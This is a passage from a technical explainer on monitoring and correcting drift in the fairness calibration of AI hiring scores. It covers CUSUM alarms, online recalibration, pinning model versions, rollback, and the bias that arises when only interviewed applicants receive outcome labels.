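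Narla then simulated drift by moving each corrected gap in a straight line 60% of the way back to its original size, and ran the CUSUM rule on the result. Of 21 combinations of model and data set, nine set off an alarm within two steps of release because the correction had never brought the gap below 0.1. Five did so seven or eight steps into the simulated drift, and seven never did. The rule can therefore distinguish a correction that never worked from one that later failed. But Narla chose the size and shape of the drift in advance, and a straight line has no weekly noise, so the trial does not show how often real drift occurs or how many false alarms to expect.

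### Refitting on a schedule or after every outcome

An employer can refit its calibration map at fixed intervals or when a monitor detects a problem. In a simulation by Nigenda and colleagues, retraining a model only when its error grew gave lower error than retraining it the same number of times on a fixed schedule. They measured the error of numerical predictions, not fairness.

If only a group's base rate has changed, the employer can estimate the new rate from 500 recent outcomes with a standard error of about 0.02, then shift the old calibration map to match. Fitting a whole new curve to so few outcomes would add noise.

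Online recalibration goes further and updates the map after every outcome. A simple version adjusts only the shift b in a Platt map:

new b = old b + η × (outcome − score)

The outcome is 1 or 0, and η sets the size of each step. If scores are too low, qualified people turn up more often than predicted and b rises. In the base-rate example, b has to rise by 0.65. With η = 0.05, it would cover about two thirds of that distance in 200 outcomes. But b would never settle, because each single outcome moves it, and it would keep wandering by about 0.16 in either direction. Near a score of 0.5, that amounts to about 0.04. With η = 0.01, the wandering would shrink to about 0.02, but the same correction would take about 1,000 outcomes. (These figures come from an approximation, not a trial.)

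Group-aware versions keep a separate b for each group, so small groups take longest to collect enough outcomes. A group with two new outcomes a week would need almost two years to collect 200. Continuous updating can also give two identical applications different scores a week apart.

### Managing updates to the model

Requesting a fixed version of a model prevents unexpected model switches. Software that requested plain "GPT-4o" switched models on 2 October 2024, while software that requested a dated version would not have. Aksoy and colleagues make dated names the first step of their method for this reason. But providers eventually retire old versions. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 4.3 with conversations its author had saved from Grok 3, which nobody can query any longer. An employer should therefore save scores as well as decisions. Even with a fixed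 version, bias can still drift when the applicants change.

Before changing the model, prompt or filters, the employer can run the old and new systems on the same labelled applications, compare the results for each group, and fit a new map. Using the same applications reduces noise. With 500 applications from a group, the estimated change in the group's interview rate has a standard error of 0.014 if the two systems disagree on one decision in ten, compared with 0.029 if each system is run on a different 500.

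If a problem appears only after the switch, reverting to the previous setup may be the quickest remedy. Nigenda and colleagues recommend this for faults such as an upstream program that starts sending data in another format. The employer has to restore the model, prompt, filters, calibration map and cutoffs together. Reverting cannot help if the applicants or the job have changed.

### Outcomes that the system itself shaped

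Refitting the calibrator can make drift worse when the system's decisions determine which outcomes its users see. For example, an employer learns whether applicants are qualified mostly by interviewing them, and a lender learns about repayment only from people who received loans.

In the group whose base rate rose to 0.45, the true positive rate is 0.70, so of 1,000 applicants, 450 are qualified and 315 of those get an interview. If the employer's records count every rejected applicant as unqualified, the recorded base rate is 0.315. That is almost the old rate of 0.30, so refitting on these records would hide nearly all of the improvement. A later refit could lower the group's scores, which would lead to fewer interviews and a still lower recorded rate.

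Leaving rejected people out of the data avoids giving them false labels, but it also leaves no outcomes below the cutoff, so the calibration map there is a guess. The people most harmed by stale scores then have no chance to prove them wrong. Sometimes interviewing low scorers who impress recruiters doesn't help much, since these people are probably more often qualified than others with the same score.

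Interviewing a small random share of the people below the cutoff is more reliable. In the example, the employer rejects 575 of the 1,000 applicants, and 135 of those rejected (23%) are qualified. If it interviews a random 5% of the rejected applicants, about 29 people, and counts each result 20 times, the estimated base rate will be right on average. Its standard error is about 0.045, so the employer would need several such rounds to measure a rise from 0.30 to 0.45 with any precision. In each round, about 22 of the people interviewed would be unqualified.
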